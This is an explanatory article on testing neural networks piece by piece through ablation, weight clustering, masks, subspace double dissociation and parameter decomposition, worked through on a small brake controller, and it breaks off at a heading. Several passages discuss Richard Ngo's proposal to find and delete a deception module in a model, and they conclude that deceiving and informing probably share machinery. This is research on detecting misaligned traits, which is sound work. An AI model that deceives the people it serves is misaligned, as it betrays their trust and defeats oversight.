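# Testing a neural network in parts: splitting it into subnetworks, running them forwards and in reverse, and searching for edge cases

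## What does it mean to test a neural network in parts?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. Engineers start with random weights, run the network on examples, and use an automatic procedure to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that improves the output. After enough rounds of this process, called training, the network can sort photographs, steer a car or continue a paragraph of text. Engineers usually test a network as a whole, by giving it inputs and counting the mistakes in its outputs. To test it in parts, a researcher isolates a piece of the network, works out what that piece computes, and checks it separately.

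### Weights, neurons and attention heads

A neural network processes numbers in a series of layers, each made up of neurons (also called units). A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a fixed offset, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is max(0, x), which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, any stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum. A neuron's output is called its activation, and the term also covers all the numbers a network computes at some internal point for a given input. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with the input.

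An invented brake controller is small enough to compute by hand. It receives the distance d to an obstacle ahead, in metres, and the car's speed v, in metres per second. Between input and output sit two neurons, or hidden units:

h1 = max(0, 2v − d)

h2 = max(0, d − 10)

h1 has a weight of 2 on speed and −1 on distance. h2 has a weight of 1 on distance, ignores speed, and has an offset of −10. The controller brakes if h1 exceeds 1 + h2, and otherwise drives on. It should brake whenever 2v − d exceeds 1, which means that two more seconds at the present speed would carry the car more than a metre past the obstacle. For example, if the obstacle is 8 metres away and the car is moving at 6 metres per second, then 2v − d is 12 − 8, so h1 = 4, and d − 10 is negative, so h2 = 0. Since 4 exceeds 1, the controller correctly brakes.

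Language models contain the same kind of neuron, along with attention heads. Nearly all language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token. In every layer, attention heads move information between tokens. For each position in the text, a head takes a weighted average of numbers computed at that position and earlier ones, using weights it recalculates for each input. Then a block of ordinary neurons, called the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each position separately. The attention heads and the MLP both add their results to a running total that the next layer reads.

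A component is any piece of a network that a researcher can isolate for testing, such as a neuron, an attention head, a part of the weights, or a subspace (a set of directions among the activations). A module is a group of components that does one job and depends little on the rest of the network. A monolithic model is a single network that engineers train end to end without imposing internal boundaries. Such models are common, and they are hard to split into modules because nothing in their construction marks where one job stops and another begins.

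The basic tool for finding out what a component contributes is ablation, which means removing the component or setting it to zero and seeing what changes. If h1 is stuck at zero, the controller's condition becomes 0 > 1 + h2, which never holds, so the car never brakes. Zero can be a strange value for a neuron that is usually active, so researchers often substitute the neuron's average activation over a dataset, which they call mean ablation. Both kinds of ablation give evidence about cause, which a correlation between a neuron's activity and its inputs does not. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods for interpreting the insides of networks, gives the example of an image classifier with a neuron that seems to detect dogs. If it does, removing it should make the classifier worse at recognizing dogs.

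### Unit tests and integration tests

Software engineers distinguish unit tests, which check one function by itself, from integration tests, which check whether functions work together. Scoring a trained network on a set of examples is like running an integration test without any unit tests. Räuker and colleagues give two reasons why a good score can mislead. The network may be used in situations that differ from those in the test set, and the objective the engineers wrote down may not match what they wanted, in which case a network can score well for the wrong reason.

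Dean Pomerleau had a neural network steering a Humvee. According to Scientific American, everything seemed to go well until the vehicle approached a bridge and swerved, and he avoided a crash by grabbing the wheel. The uneventful drives before that had tested the whole system, and it had passed. Back in the lab, he tried to look inside the network to find where it had gone wrong, and this work became part of his thesis.

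*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, compares the shift from testing networks from the outside to testing their internals with psychology's move from behaviourism, which studied only observable behaviour, to cognitive neuroscience. But a researcher can read and alter every number in a network, which nobody can do with a brain.

To test a neural network in parts, a tester first splits it into subnetworks, which are sets of weights or neurons that can run by themselves. In the brake controller, h1 and h2 are the obvious subnetworks. The tester can then run a subnetwork forwards from chosen inputs, for example to find what h1 outputs at 8 metres and 6 metres per second, or in reverse from a chosen output, for example to find which distances and speeds make h1 equal to 4. The tester can also search for edge cases, which are unusual or extreme inputs on which a system may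 depart from its normal behaviour. For an agent, the edge cases that matter are those where it picks a bad action, such as driving on when it should brake.

### The 2013 argument about transparency

The case for this kind of inspection is older than today's language models. In *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI, summarized what it took to be the common view. In that view, black-box testing, which covers only inputs and outputs, gives some confidence in a system, and a system that people can inspect allows further checks. But many of the most useful AI methods were among the hardest to inspect.

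MIRI's usual example of a system that is hard to understand and verify was the neural network. It drew on an engineering literature that already distrusted neural networks. Nusser wrote in 2009 that experts in safety-related fields regard them with suspicion even when they score well, because nobody can prove that they perform well on every combination of inputs. Kurd described a network's behaviour in 2005 as "scattered across its weights and links". Decision trees and systems of logical rules are easier to check, because an engineer can say what each rule is for and sometimes prove that it works. But even for these systems, proofs seldom covered the whole system. In CICS, an IBM transaction-processing product often cited as a success for formal proof, formal techniques covered about a tenth of the code. A proof also depends on its specification, which has to anticipate the hazards.

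A thread on the discussion forum LessWrong about the post *Transparency in safety-critical systems* contains early proposals for testing piece by piece. One commenter suggested building systems in layers with a check inside each layer, on the model of unit and integration tests, so that nobody would have to validate every combination of inputs. Another replied that formal verification already works this way, by proving that each component does its job and then that the combination does its job provided the components do. The second proof is easy to forget, and passing unit tests does not provide it.

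A third commenter gave quicksort as an example of what outside testing misses. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, usually takes on the order of n × log n steps to sort a list of n items. Someone who times it on a thousand large random lists will probably conclude that it always does. But for rare arrangements the number of steps grows like n². For a million items, that means a trillion steps instead of roughly twenty million, and an attacker who reads the code can construct such a list. Someone objected that no serious tester would rely on random lists, and that careful black-box testing would find the slow case very soon. This is fair for quicksort, whose bad inputs are well known, but such testing helps less with a system whose bad inputs nobody has thought of.

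Another commenter in the thread argued that transparency does harm because the names and comments in source code suggest to reviewers what each piece is for, and they stop testing for anything else. This commenter wanted two teams to build the same system separately and attack each other's versions blind. Even this plan involved splitting systems into smaller parts to build and test separately.

All these proposals were about systems that people design, and designed software is already divided into parts. MIRI's post had said that one can at least ask a Bayes net (a diagram of named variables linked by probabilities) what it "believes" about X. A commenter replied that this assumes the net has a node corresponding exactly to X, and that we know which node it is and how we know. Someone else pointed out that a Bayes net can answer many questions that match no single node. That is true, but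 the designer of a Bayes net has usually named its nodes, and nobody has done this for a trained neural network.

MIRI's post did mention one way to find out what a node is for, and it already involves running a part in reverse. Ng noted in 2011 that one can ask which inputs would activate a particular node most, and used this to show what visual features a network had learned from images.

In 2017 the blogger Bayesian Investor gave a fuller reply to the charge of opacity, objecting to phrases like "black box" and "impossible to find out even in principle". The blogger argued that a network's choice can always be explained as a long sum of inputs, each multiplied by a number, with perhaps twenty or a thousand terms. On this account, networks are hard to understand mostly because the information in them is complicated, like the tax code or a large, neglected software project. The blogger added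 that people ask too much of an explanation. They want it to be in ordinary language, free of arbitrary-looking numbers, and short enough to keep in mind, without losing any information.

This is right about access, but it doesn't solve the tester's problem. A unit test needs a statement of what the unit should do. We have one for h1, a hand-made measure of how far the car would overshoot, but not for the 700th term of a sum that training produced. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the same contrast when he says that people program ordinary software but "grow" generative AI. In 2022 the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of research articles on the insides of language models, compared understanding activations to reading a computer's memory. A program's memory makes sense because we can divide it into variables and reason about each one, so researchers need a way to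 divide activations into pieces that make sense separately.

### Removing unwanted modules

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed looking for much larger pieces. He starts from brains, which resemble artificial networks in that they learn over time and spread what they represent across many neurons. Neuroscientists have tied skills such as language use and memory consolidation to particular regions. Knowing the region does not explain the skill, but it makes the skill far easier to study. A single trained network might also develop such regions. Ngo calls this emergent modularity, as opposed to architectural modularity, in which engineers join several networks that they trained for different objectives.

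If densely connected groups of neurons also carry out distinct functions, researchers could look for the group responsible for an unwanted trait, such as deception or aggression, and set its weights to zero. This would also remove some wanted abilities, so they would train the network further, hoping that those abilities return and the trait does not. They would only need to locate the group, perhaps with crude measurements, and would not have to interpret the network's individual thoughts. Ngo also suggested an idea he called highly speculative, which was to deliberately train agents to misbehave in limited ways so that the misbehaviour collects in a module that engineers can remove.

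The argument depends on structure matching function, and the evidence for that was mixed when he wrote. The analogy with brains is also imperfect. Signals between nearby brain cells take less energy and time than signals between distant ones, which could push the brain towards local clusters. A standard artificial network, where each neuron in a layer typically connects to every neuron in the next, has no such pressure. Later work also gives some reason for caution about cutting networks into parts. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), a study of how to extract particular skills from a large general model into a small one, reports that skills often do not sit entirely within any set of removable components. Removing components could still beat the main alternative, training a small model to imitate the large one. A skill can therefore be concentrated enough for cutting to be useful and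 still leave traces elsewhere, which would worry someone testing for a trait like deception. Anthropic has since tried adding small removable modules during training to hold knowledge with both harmful and harmless uses, which avoids having to find the relevant components afterwards.

### Why one neuron is often a poor unit

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This makes them difficult to test individually, even though they seem like natural small parts to test because the network is built from them. Räuker and colleagues cite a neuron that responded to both cat faces and cars. They warn that such neurons are more likely to be interpreted wrongly or incompletely, and that attackers can exploit them.

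The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. (A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a cat".) For example, two neurons can store three features. The two activations form a point on a plane, and each feature gets its own direction, 120 degrees from the others: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer measures how strongly A is present by multiplying the two activations by A's two coordinates and adding the results. When the input contains only A, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and for C, and max(0, x) sets the negative values to 0. The scheme needs fewer neurons and works as long as the features rarely occur together. When B and C do occur together, each is read at half strength.

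Suppose we test the first neuron by itself. Its activation is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. Setting it to zero removes A and reduces B and C to three-quarters strength, so this test can't isolate any one of the three, however carefully we run it.

In larger networks the sharing can go much further. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model built so that each neuron has one readable meaning, and a conventional, dense block of neurons trained to reproduce what the readable neurons compute. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the readable ones, though this figure comes from a single test model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that single-meaning and mixed neurons can coexist in the same layer, and that a network may give its most important or most frequent features their own neurons while compressing the others. If so, testing neuron by neuron works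 best on common behaviour and worst on rare behaviour, including edge cases.

There is good evidence on the neuron's side as well. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with about eight billion weights, makes verbs agree with their subjects. In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb should be "does" rather than "do". They took as their measure m the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb form, ranked neurons by their estimated influence on m, kept the top few, and mean-ablated the rest. Their test of the kept set C is

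faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the kept neurons reproduce the full preference for the right verb. They also ran the test the other way round, ablating only the kept neurons, where the same ratio should fall to 0. About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both counts.

Measuring activations inside the MLP block, straight after the activation function, gave sets a hundred times smaller than measuring the block's output. They attribute this to the function acting on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a meaning that individual coordinates of the output lack. Neurons' reputation for being hard to interpret may therefore come partly from measuring in the wrong place. Still, the result covers about 200 neurons acting together on a few sentence templates. It does not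 show that any one of them has a single meaning, or what they do in text about something else.

Researchers who decide against using neurons as the parts usually use units learned by a second network instead. One such network is the transcoder, which imitates an MLP block. It has more units than the block but uses only a few at a time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many of these units track a single neuron of the original model. The others captured many additional concepts that people could interpret, but only the units that track a neuron reappeared when the transcoder was trained again from a different random starting point.

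## Do trained networks come apart into modules by themselves?

Groups of neurons may make better parts than single neurons, if a trained network contains groups that can be treated separately. Filan's doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), connects this to the hope of reading a network as a computer program with many steps. Parts of the network would have to run independently enough to make sense in isolation, and each would have to carry out a recognizable subroutine. Engineers do not build such parts into a monolithic model, so training would have to produce them.

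A network can be modular in two senses. It has structural modularity if its neurons fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. Checking this requires only the weights. It has functional modularity if a group of components does one job, so that damaging the group harms that job and little else. Checking this requires running the network and knowing what the jobs are. Ngo's plan to find a deception module by its dense connections and then delete it works only if the same group of neurons has both properties.

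### Dividing a network like a graph

In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), Filan, Hod and colleagues looked for structural modularity with a method from network science, the field that studies communities in social and biological networks. They turned the neural network into a graph in which every neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. An edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers if a nonzero weight connects them, and its strength is the absolute value of that weight.

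They then score a division of the graph into k groups by its normalized cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = W(X₁, rest) / vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest) / vol(Xₖ)

W(X, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave group X. vol(X) is the sum, over all neurons in X, of each neuron's total edge strength. A low n-cut means little of the connection strength crosses between groups.

The brake controller has five nodes: speed v, distance d, the hidden units h1 and h2, and the decision. The edge from v to h1 has strength 2, and the edges d–h1, d–h2, h1–decision and h2–decision have strength 1. If v and h1 form one group and the other three nodes form another, two edges cross the boundary, d–h1 and h1–decision, with a total strength of 2. Each group has a volume of 6, so the n-cut is 2/6 + 2/6 = 2/3, and no other division into two groups has a lower n-cut. Suppose we pick a group at random, then pick one of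 its connections with probability proportional to strength, counting connections inside the group twice. The chance that the connection leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by the number of groups, k, which here is 1/3.

The example also shows how much the graph leaves out. h1 depends on the distance as much as on the speed, but the method puts the distance in the other group. The method also ignores signs, so it treats the connection from h2, which reduces braking, like the connection from h1, which increases it.

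A real network has far too many possible divisions to try them all, so Filan, Hod and colleagues used spectral clustering, a standard approximation:

1. Put the edge strengths in a square table A, with one row and one column for each neuron. Make a second table D with each neuron's total edge strength on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
2. Compute D⁻¹(D − A), called the normalized Laplacian, and find its k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a list with one number per neuron, and strongly connected neurons tend to get similar numbers.
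3. Treat each neuron's k numbers as its coordinates in space, and sort the neurons into k clusters of nearby points.

A low n-cut could come just from the mix of weights that training produces, such as a few large ones and many zeros. To rule this out, they shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times, clustered every shuffled copy, and checked whether the real network had a lower n-cut than all of them. Each copy has the same weights in different places, so any difference in n-cut must come from how training arranged them.

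### What pruning and dropout did

The 2020 experiments used small networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to classify images from standard collections of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). To imitate the brain's pressure towards few connections, Filan, Hod and colleagues kept training the networks after ordinary training while pruning them, which means setting weights to zero, until 90% of the weights were gone. They also trained a second batch of networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. They trained ten networks for each row below and divided each one into four clusters.

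| Images | Dropout | Average n-cut, trained | Average n-cut, shuffled | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

Networks with fresh random weights scored between 2.3 and 2.45. Dividing a score by four gives the share of a cluster's connection strength that leads out of the cluster. That share is about 60% in an untrained network, about 50% in a pruned and shuffled network, and 43% in the best batch of trained networks. Much of the gain over an untrained network therefore comes from having few weights left, and their arrangement adds a few points more. Filan, Hod and colleagues concede that the trained networks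 are "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", which seems right.

The effect of dropout was a surprise. One would expect it to spread connections out, since a neuron can't rely on a few inputs that might vanish, but it made the networks more clustered on all three collections. CIFAR-10 without dropout went the other way, and five of those ten networks were less clustered than every one of their own shuffles. (They were also poor classifiers, with 42% accuracy.)

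They also tested whether the clusters come from the training procedure or from learning, by training networks on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 such images the networks learned nothing, and after pruning they were no more clustered than their shuffles. With only 3,000 images, networks without dropout memorized the labels, and each of the ten was more clustered than every one of its shuffles. Clustering therefore seems to accompany learning, even when a network only memorizes random labels.

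The group now directs readers to two later papers in place of this one. One of them, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), switches to 12 clusters and larger networks. Pruning did not make small convolutional networks (the usual design for images, in which each neuron scans the picture with a small filter) more clustered than their shuffles. A medium-sized convolutional network on CIFAR-10 usually wasn't more clustered either, unless it was trained with both pruning and dropout. But six well-known classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, were more clustered than their shuffles, and the group reports that such networks reliably exceed 99 of 100 shuffles.

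Filan and colleagues also tried to cause clustering by choosing a task that splits in two. They placed two digits side by side in one image and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum. A network could process each half of the image separately and then combine the results. For comparison, they trained other networks to name the class of two digits that always matched. The networks that had to add were more clustered relative to their shuffles, but their raw n-cut was no lower. If even a task that divides this obviously has only a weak effect on the weights, a tester should not expect the weights of a general-purpose model to show clear divisions.

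### Whether the clusters do anything

These results don't show what a cluster does. The 2020 paper began to investigate this by disabling the part of a cluster that lay in a single layer and measuring accuracy. In one Fashion-MNIST network, divided into ten clusters, the researchers counted a part as important if it made up at least 5% of its layer, if disabling it reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point, and if that drop exceeded those from disabling 100 random sets of the same size. Some parts met all three criteria, but many were too small or had little effect on accuracy. The researchers warned that their work "provides almost no understanding of the specific function of 'modules'".

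Hod, Filan and colleagues turned this into a systematic test with two criteria in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). A cluster is important if removing it hurts the network's accuracy, and coherent if its neurons respond to related things. They compared each cluster's neurons in each layer with 19 random sets of the same size from that layer.

They reported two statistics for importance. The Fisher statistic rises above 0.98, its value under pure chance, when unusually many clusters do more damage if removed than nearly all the random sets of neurons they are compared with. The effect measure describes the typical cluster, and equals 1 when removing it does as much damage as removing a random set. For one ImageNet classifier, clustering by weights gave 2.54 and 1.21, so both statistics favoured the clusters. For a CIFAR-10 classifier they were 1.50 and 0.68,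 so some clusters mattered a great deal while the typical one mattered less than a random set of neurons.

The results on coherence were also mixed. Hod and colleagues measured it by searching for a single image that excites a whole cluster as strongly as possible. For most networks and ways of clustering, unusually many clusters could be excited more strongly this way than random sets of neurons, which suggests that the neurons in those clusters respond to related features. But the clusters did not specialize in particular classes, such as dogs. Removing a cluster spread the damage across classes at least as evenly as removing random neurons did. Clustering by weights alone worked about as well as clustering by which neurons were active together, and it needs no data.

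In his thesis, Filan concludes from both lines of work that clustering finds important and coherent groups, "although not all groups of neurons found are so". Hod and colleagues fairly describe it as a way to screen for groups worth studying. A tester still needs more than clustering to write a unit test, because clustering can identify a part without showing what that part should do.

### Starting from the job

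Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, worked in the opposite direction, first picking a job and then looking for the weights that do it. They studied weights rather than neurons because two computations can use the same neuron but different weights.

The researchers take a trained network and freeze its weights. They give every weight a probability of staying in the network, starting at 0.9. They repeatedly draw a random selection of weights according to these probabilities, run the remaining network on examples of the chosen job, and adjust the probabilities to improve its answers. A penalty pushes every probability down, so that only weights needed for the job stay. At the end they keep the weights whose probability is above one half. This selection is called a mask. It only keeps or removes weights, because a mask that also rescaled them could change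 the function that the network computes.

In the brake controller, suppose the job is to decide correctly when the obstacle is at most 10 metres away. At those distances h2 is always 0, so the mask can drop both weights that touch h2 and keep the other three. A mask that also had to reproduce the controller's decisions at longer distances would keep all five. Csordás and colleagues measure the overlap between two masks in two ways. Intersection over union divides the number of shared weights by the number that either job uses, which gives 3/5. Intersection over minimum divides the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller set, which gives 3/3 = 1 and means that one module lies wholly inside the other.

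They asked whether networks have two properties of a good modular design. Specialization means using different weights for different functions, and reuse means using the same weights whenever the same function recurs.

To test specialization, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, keeping the last two digits of the answer, with an extra input that specifies the operation. The masks for adding and multiplying shared many weights near the input and output, where both operations use the same neurons, and fewer in between. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When they ran a plain feedforward network with only its addition weights and set the operation input to multiplication, it tended to add, so there was some specialization.

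In this experiment, a network received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d, each through its own inputs and outputs. One adder would have been enough for both sums, but the network learned addition twice. The masks for the two sums hardly overlapped, and removing weights confirmed that they were independent. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights for a + b from an LSTM (a network that works in steps and carries numbers from one step to the next), its accuracy on a + b fell from 100% to 2%, while its accuracy on c + d stayed at 100%. Removing the weights for c + d left 2% accuracy on c + d and 99% on a + b.

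This is a double dissociation, where removing A harms job 1 but not job 2, and removing B does the reverse. Neuropsychologists value this pattern in patients with brain injuries because a one-sided result has a simpler explanation. If damage to A harms only job 1, job 1 may just be the harder job, which any damage would have harmed. But the adders show that a clean double dissociation can also separate two copies of the same function. Someone who isolates the a + b adder and tests it thoroughly has learned nothing about c + d, even though the specification of the whole network mentions only one operation.

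Csordás and colleagues also used masks to test whether networks combine their modules into general rules. The SCAN dataset contains commands such as "jump twice", which a network must translate into JUMP JUMP. They trained networks on the full range of commands, then trained a mask on a restricted set in which "jump" never appeared in combination with other words. If the network applied a general rule for "twice", the mask would keep that rule, because the restricted set still needed it. But the masked network did badly on commands that combined "jump" with other words, and the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action. They concluded that the network had learned weights for particular combinations, and that its modules did not form a compositional solution. Performance dropped similarly on school mathematics problems when they trained masks on easy problems and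 tested them on hard ones that followed the same rules.

A search over masks can build a solution as well as uncover one, which weakens this argument. Ramanujan and colleagues found in 2019 that networks with random, untrained weights already contain subnetworks that classify images well. The penalty favours the smallest subnetwork that handles the restricted commands, and this may be a shortcut that the full network never uses. The double-addition result has less of this problem, because its evidence is that removing certain weights breaks one sum and leaves the other working. The brake controller shows a limit that applies in both cases. A mask trained on near obstacles finds a module that contains no trace of h2, so testing that module can't reveal what h2 does at 30 metres.

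Csordás and colleagues also found weights in image classifiers that were used for a single class. When they trained a mask without any airplane images, the masked network lost much of its ability to recognize airplanes but recognized the other classes almost as well as before. It mistook airplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues, however, found almost no class specialization in clusters of neurons. Both results can be true if classes share neurons but use different weights, which would fit the comparison with wires.

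### Modules spread across all the neurons

Clustering splits a network by neurons and masking splits it by weights, but a module could also be a set of directions in activation space. The network's jobs could then be separate even if every neuron took part in all of them.

Suppose job 1 uses a number a and job 2 uses a number b, and the network stores a + b in one neuron and a − b in another. With a = 3 and b = 1, the activations are 4 and 2. A later layer recovers a as half their sum and b as half their difference. If a tester sets the a + b neuron to zero, the later layer computes a = 1 and b = −1, so both jobs go wrong and the tester concludes that the network is not modular. But a tester who knows the scheme can set a itself to zero by changing the activations to 1 and −1. The later layer then computes a = 0 and b = 1, so only job 1 fails.

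Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) built a method around this idea in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They multiply a layer's activations h by a matrix Q and split the result into three blocks: a subspace for job A, a subspace for job B, and a residual for everything else. They define three levels of modularity by what Q is allowed to do.

- **Unit level.** Q only reorders the neurons, so each job must have its own neurons.
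- **Orthogonal level.** Q may rotate the axes. This is enough for the a + b and a − b scheme, because the directions for a and b are at right angles.
- **Linear level.** Q may be any invertible matrix, within a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others. If the neurons stored a + b and b, the two directions would meet at 45 degrees. No rotation could give each its own axis, but a skewed set of axes could.

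Each level contains the one before it, so a network that is modular at the unit level is modular at all three.

They train Q so that block A alone contains enough information to answer job A, and likewise for block B. Then they test it by a stricter standard. While the network runs on fresh trials, they convert its activations with Q at every time step, set one block to zero, convert back, and let the network carry on. They score the outcome with the double dissociation index (DDI):

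DDI = max( min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0 )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the drops in accuracy on each job from removing its own subspace, and c₁ and c₂ are the drops from removing the other job's subspace. The index is the smaller of the intended effects, s₁ and s₂, minus the larger of the side effects, c₁ and c₂.

In one of their experiments, a recurrent network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal indicates which of them to report. The intact network gets 87.2% right on both. Without the motion subspace it gets 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour, and without the colour subspace it gets 84.6% on motion and 55.8% on colour. The intended drops in accuracy are 0.364 and 0.314, and the side effects are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. This score is stronger than it looks. The index can reach 1 in principle, but guessing gives 50% on this task, so a network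 that starts at 87% could hardly score above 0.37.

The main test used networks that had learned 11 tasks modelled on laboratory experiments. It compared two tasks with nothing in common. In "Anti" the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in "DM1" it must report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks had softplus neurons, which compute a smoothed version of max(0, x), and others had tanh neurons, which squeeze any input into the range from −1 to 1. Earlier work had found distinct groups of specialized neurons in softplus networks but not in tanh networks, and many took this to mean that tanh networks are not modular.

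| Network and pair of jobs | Unit level | Orthogonal level | Linear level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, Anti and DM1 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, Anti and DM1 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | near 0 | near 0 | 0.28 |

The tanh networks score 0 when the tester removes one group of neurons at a time. A more thorough search for the best way to assign neurons to Anti and DM1 raised the score only to 0.08. The score is 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a linear map, so the two jobs are separable, but along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Separating motion from colour takes axes that are not at right angles, so a rotation is not enough.

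The exact values are somewhat uncertain. The softplus network scores slightly lower at the linear level than after a rotation. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the search does not always find the best Q. The linear scores of 0.70 and 0.47 also match the highest that Saha and colleagues report across all the subspace sizes and stretching limits they tried.

A flexible enough map might produce a separation that the network does not have. To test for this in the motion and colour networks, they replaced the learned Q with random maps that stretch space by the same amounts, and the index fell to 0.001. When they shuffled the correct answers before training Q, it reached only 0.01. Some pairs of tasks did not separate whatever they tried. DM1 and DlyDM1, which make the same comparison except that DlyDM1 adds a delay between the stimuli, never scored above 0.052 in softplus networks and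 scored 0.000 in tanh networks. A pair that shared its core computation and differed in which stimuli to attend to did no better. These failures support the method, since it ought to fail on tasks that use the same machinery.

### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues also applied the method to pretrained image and language models. The paper's abstract reports that content and style in images, and syntax and semantics in text, "dissociate under subspace ablation", but the experiments in the main text and appendix measure retrieval instead. The researchers take an image, find its nearest neighbours using only the coordinates in one subspace, and count how many share its content or its style.

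By this measure, many models separate clearly. Under a linear map, neighbours in the style subspace of Swin-Base, an image transformer, shared the image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace, and the corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. When Q could only reorder neurons, the style ratio was 1.1. The ResNet family of image classifiers hardly separated at all, and both ratios for ResNet-50 were near 1.2 even under a linear map. In GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the subspaces for grammar and meaning separated well under a linear map but not at all when Q could only reorder neurons. The evidence for meaning is a little weaker than this suggests, because sentences with the same meaning often share words.

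Retrieval shows that certain directions contain information about style, but not that the model uses those directions. In the researchers' own motion and colour networks, an older method found one direction that accounted for 77% of the variation in the motion signal and another that did about as well for colour, yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The researchers suggest removing the content subspace from an image model and checking whether the model stops recognizing objects but can still judge textures. Until someone does that, the evidence for functional modules of this sort comes only from recurrent networks with 256 neurons.

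### What a subspace lets a tester do

Where the double dissociation holds, a tester can turn off the part of the network that does one task, confirm that the network can still do another, and look for behaviour that should have disappeared but didn't. If the network makes a mistake in Anti trials and still makes it after the Anti subspace is removed, the cause is outside that subspace.

The Anti subspace cannot be run alone on chosen inputs, as the subnetwork h1 can. A subspace is a set of coordinates for activations, and the weights that compute those activations may still serve every job at once. To get parts that run by themselves, researchers have to split the weights too, or train the network from the start to keep its jobs separate.

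In the motion and colour networks, removing the residual, which is everything outside the two subspaces, cut accuracy on both tasks from 87% to about 72%. Both tasks depended on something outside the two modules, and a tester who checked only those modules would have missed it.

The method also requires both tasks to be known beforehand, with labelled examples of each, and so far it handles two tasks at a time. Saha and colleagues ran their ablations on 500 new trials per task, of the same kinds the network had trained on. These trials provide little evidence about unusual inputs, on which the Anti subspace might start to influence DM1.

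The overlapping tasks may have exposed the hardest limit. Ngo hoped to remove deception and keep the rest, but a model that deceives someone probably uses much of what it needs to inform them: knowledge of the facts, an estimate of what the listener believes, and fluent language. Deceiving and informing therefore look more like DM1 and its delayed version than like Anti and DM1. A tester might still find a small direction that separates honest from deceptive answers, but these results give no reason to expect a separate module behind it.

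## Can a network's weights be split into working parts?

Removing a subspace shows what a network can't do without it, but a part that runs by itself needs its own weights. Csordás and colleagues picked out such weights with masks, and a mask can only keep a weight or drop it. If a network packs many features into few neurons, one weight may serve several jobs. A weight of 2 could be 1.5 for one job plus 0.5 for another. Parameter decomposition allows for this. Researchers write the network's full list of weights as a sum of several lists of the same length, called parameter components, and look for components with four properties:

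- They add up to the original weights.
- The network needs only a few of them on any one input.
- Removing the others on that input, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output the same.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

Many sets of components have the first property, and the other three have to pick out a good set. The weights from the brake controller's inputs to its hidden units make a small table:

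| | from speed v | from distance d |
|---|---|---|
| to h1 | 2 | −1 |
| to h2 | 0 | 1 |

We could split this table by rows, so that component P1 contains the two weights into h1 and P2 contains the single weight into h2. Or we could split it by columns, so that Q1 contains the weight from the speed input and Q2 contains the two weights from the distance input. P1 and P2 add up to the table, as do Q1 and Q2. To compare the two splits, we treat the controller's output as a braking score, h1 − h2 − 1, which is positive whenever the controller brakes.

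At 8 metres and 6 metres per second the score is 4 − 0 − 1 = 3. Scaling P2 down by any amount leaves h2 at 0, so the controller needs only P1. In the column split the controller needs both components, because h1 depends on speed and distance. Without Q1 the score falls to −1, and without Q2 it rises to 11. The row split therefore does better on this input, and it also matches what the two units compute. In a large trained network nobody knows the right split, so researchers start from random components and train them until they nearly have the four properties.

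### From attributions to random masks

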